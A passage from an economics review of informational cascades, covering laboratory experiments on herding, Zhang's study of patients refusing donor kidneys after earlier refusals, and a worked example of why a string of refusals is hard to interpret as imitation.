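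When signals were private, subjects who saw others' guesses also did significantly better than those who saw only their own signals. In the last round, someone who used only her own signals could be right about 81 percent of the time, and someone who knew the whole group's signals more than 99 percent. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, so members of the larger groups missed much of the information in one another's signals.

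These results show that imitation can help, but they do not test Banerjee's kind of wrong herd, because new signals give everyone repeated chances to correct a mistake.

In a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, which Agranov and colleagues describe, subjects would on average have done better to ignore everyone else's choices. Four people chose at the same time in each period, after seeing the choices from earlier periods. Choices within a period therefore all reflected the same earlier choices, and a correct Bayesian would sometimes have gone against recent choices to avoid counting the older ones more than once. Subjects rarely did this. So people can give others' choices too little weight in one setting and too much in another.

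None of these experiments can produce confounded learning, because all subjects want to make the correct prediction and everyone knows it. A test of confounded learning would need subjects with opposed preferences hidden from one another, or subjects who see results but not choices.

### Refused kidneys

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what signals people received or which choice was right. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhang in which patients refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. The setting closely resembles the theory, since patients decide in order and a refusal may reflect something the next patient doesn't know, but a string of refusals is still hard to interpret.

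Suppose half of all kidneys have a flaw that doctors can see but the researcher cannot. Patients refuse a flawed kidney 90 percent of the time and a sound one 30 percent of the time, without knowing what anyone else decided. The first patient refuses 60 percent of all kidneys. The second refuses 75 percent of those the first refused, and the third refuses 84 percent of those both refused. Refusal seems to spread down the queue, although no patient influences another.

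A better test would compare similar kidneys, some of which the first patient had refused for purely personal reasons, such as a fever that day. If later patients did not know the reason and still refused these kidneys more often, they would probably be inferring poor quality from the first refusal. But each refusal takes time, and a kidney deteriorates outside the body, so the researcher would have to compare kidneys that had waited equally long.

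Choices alone cannot show whether people are acting rationally. Goeree and colleagues show that, in the binary-signal model with an even prior, any sequence of choices is consistent with rational play for some set of private signals. For example, three refusals followed by an acceptance could mean that the first patient had a bad signal, the next two copied her with signals of either kind, and the fourth had a good signal. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* similarly notes that the causes of herding in financial markets are difficult to separate because data on private beliefs are lacking.

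Showing that the herd is wrong requires different evidence. A patient who refuses a kidney makes a mistake only if she would have done better with it than by waiting for another. If someone further down the queue accepts the kidney and recovers, it worked for that person, but a patient near the top might still have been right to wait for a closer match.

A herd that refuses an option also produces less evidence about it than one that accepts it. Conlon, Healy and Yoon describe the same asymmetry for restaurants with customer ratings. If diners herd to a bad restaurant, their poor ratings eventually lead others to stay away, but if they herd away from a good one, nobody eats there and no new ratings appear. Likewise, if every patient refuses a kidney, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.
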